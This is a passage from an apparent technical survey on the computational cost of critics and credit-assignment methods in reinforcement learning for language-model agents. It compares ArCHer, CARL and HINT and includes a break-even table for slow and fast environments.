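ArCHer's 100-fold saving is in attempts in the environment, compared with token-level PPO on a GPT-2 policy. AgentPRM's eightfold saving is in test-time computation, compared with other reward models. Zhang also describes CARL, which matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. In the 131,000-token example, training accounts for three quarters of the policy's computation, so CARL would save at most 54% of the policy's total computation and no environment time.

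A ratio also depends on how good the baseline is, so ArCHer's ratio might be smaller against a PPO set-up that reused some of its data. Model size also changes the balance between computation and interaction, because a larger policy needs more computation for each attempt while the environment takes just as long. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited, only 21 gave a direct figure for the overhead of their credit assignment.

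### Slow environments and expensive model calls

A break-even calculation is more useful than a headline ratio. Let $c$ be the policy's own computation per attempt, $e$ the cost of the environment in the same units, and $x$ the computation that a critic adds. The critic pays for itself if it reduces the number of attempts needed by at least

$$\frac{x}{e + c + x}.$$

The table applies this to the 64-turn example, first with a free environment and then with one that costs nine times as much as the policy's computation:

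| Addition | Attempts it must save, free environment | Attempts it must save, slow environment |
|---|---|---|
| Value critic, same size as the policy | 50% | 9% |
| One retrospective critique | 20% | 2% |
| Critique at every turn, with caching | 22% | 3% |
| Critique at every turn, without caching | 89% | 45% |

When the environment is slow, almost any critic is worth trying if it makes attempts more informative. A single retrospective critique adds the least overhead of the options in the table. Off-policy value critics such as ArCHer's are also useful because they can learn from old attempts. Monte Carlo continuations are the worst choice in this setting, and large GRPO groups also require a lot of interaction.

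When model calls are the bottleneck, the size of the critic matters most. Experiments by Shan and colleagues and in VETTA suggest that a value critic can be small. Even if the environment took no compute to run, a value critic with a tenth of the policy's parameters would have to save only 9% of attempts to make up for its own compute, less than either kind of written critique would. Written critiques are harder to shrink because a small judge may not recognise the mistake. A judge ten times the policy's size would have to save 72% of attempts, even if it wrote only one retrospective critique per attempt.

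Few experiments directly measure how many attempts critiques save. HINT did slightly better than GRPO while using one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight. If both methods visited each task equally often, HINT used 88% fewer attempts, which saves far more computation than one retrospective critique requires. But HINT's teacher also re-scores every turn, which takes more computation than a single retrospective pass.
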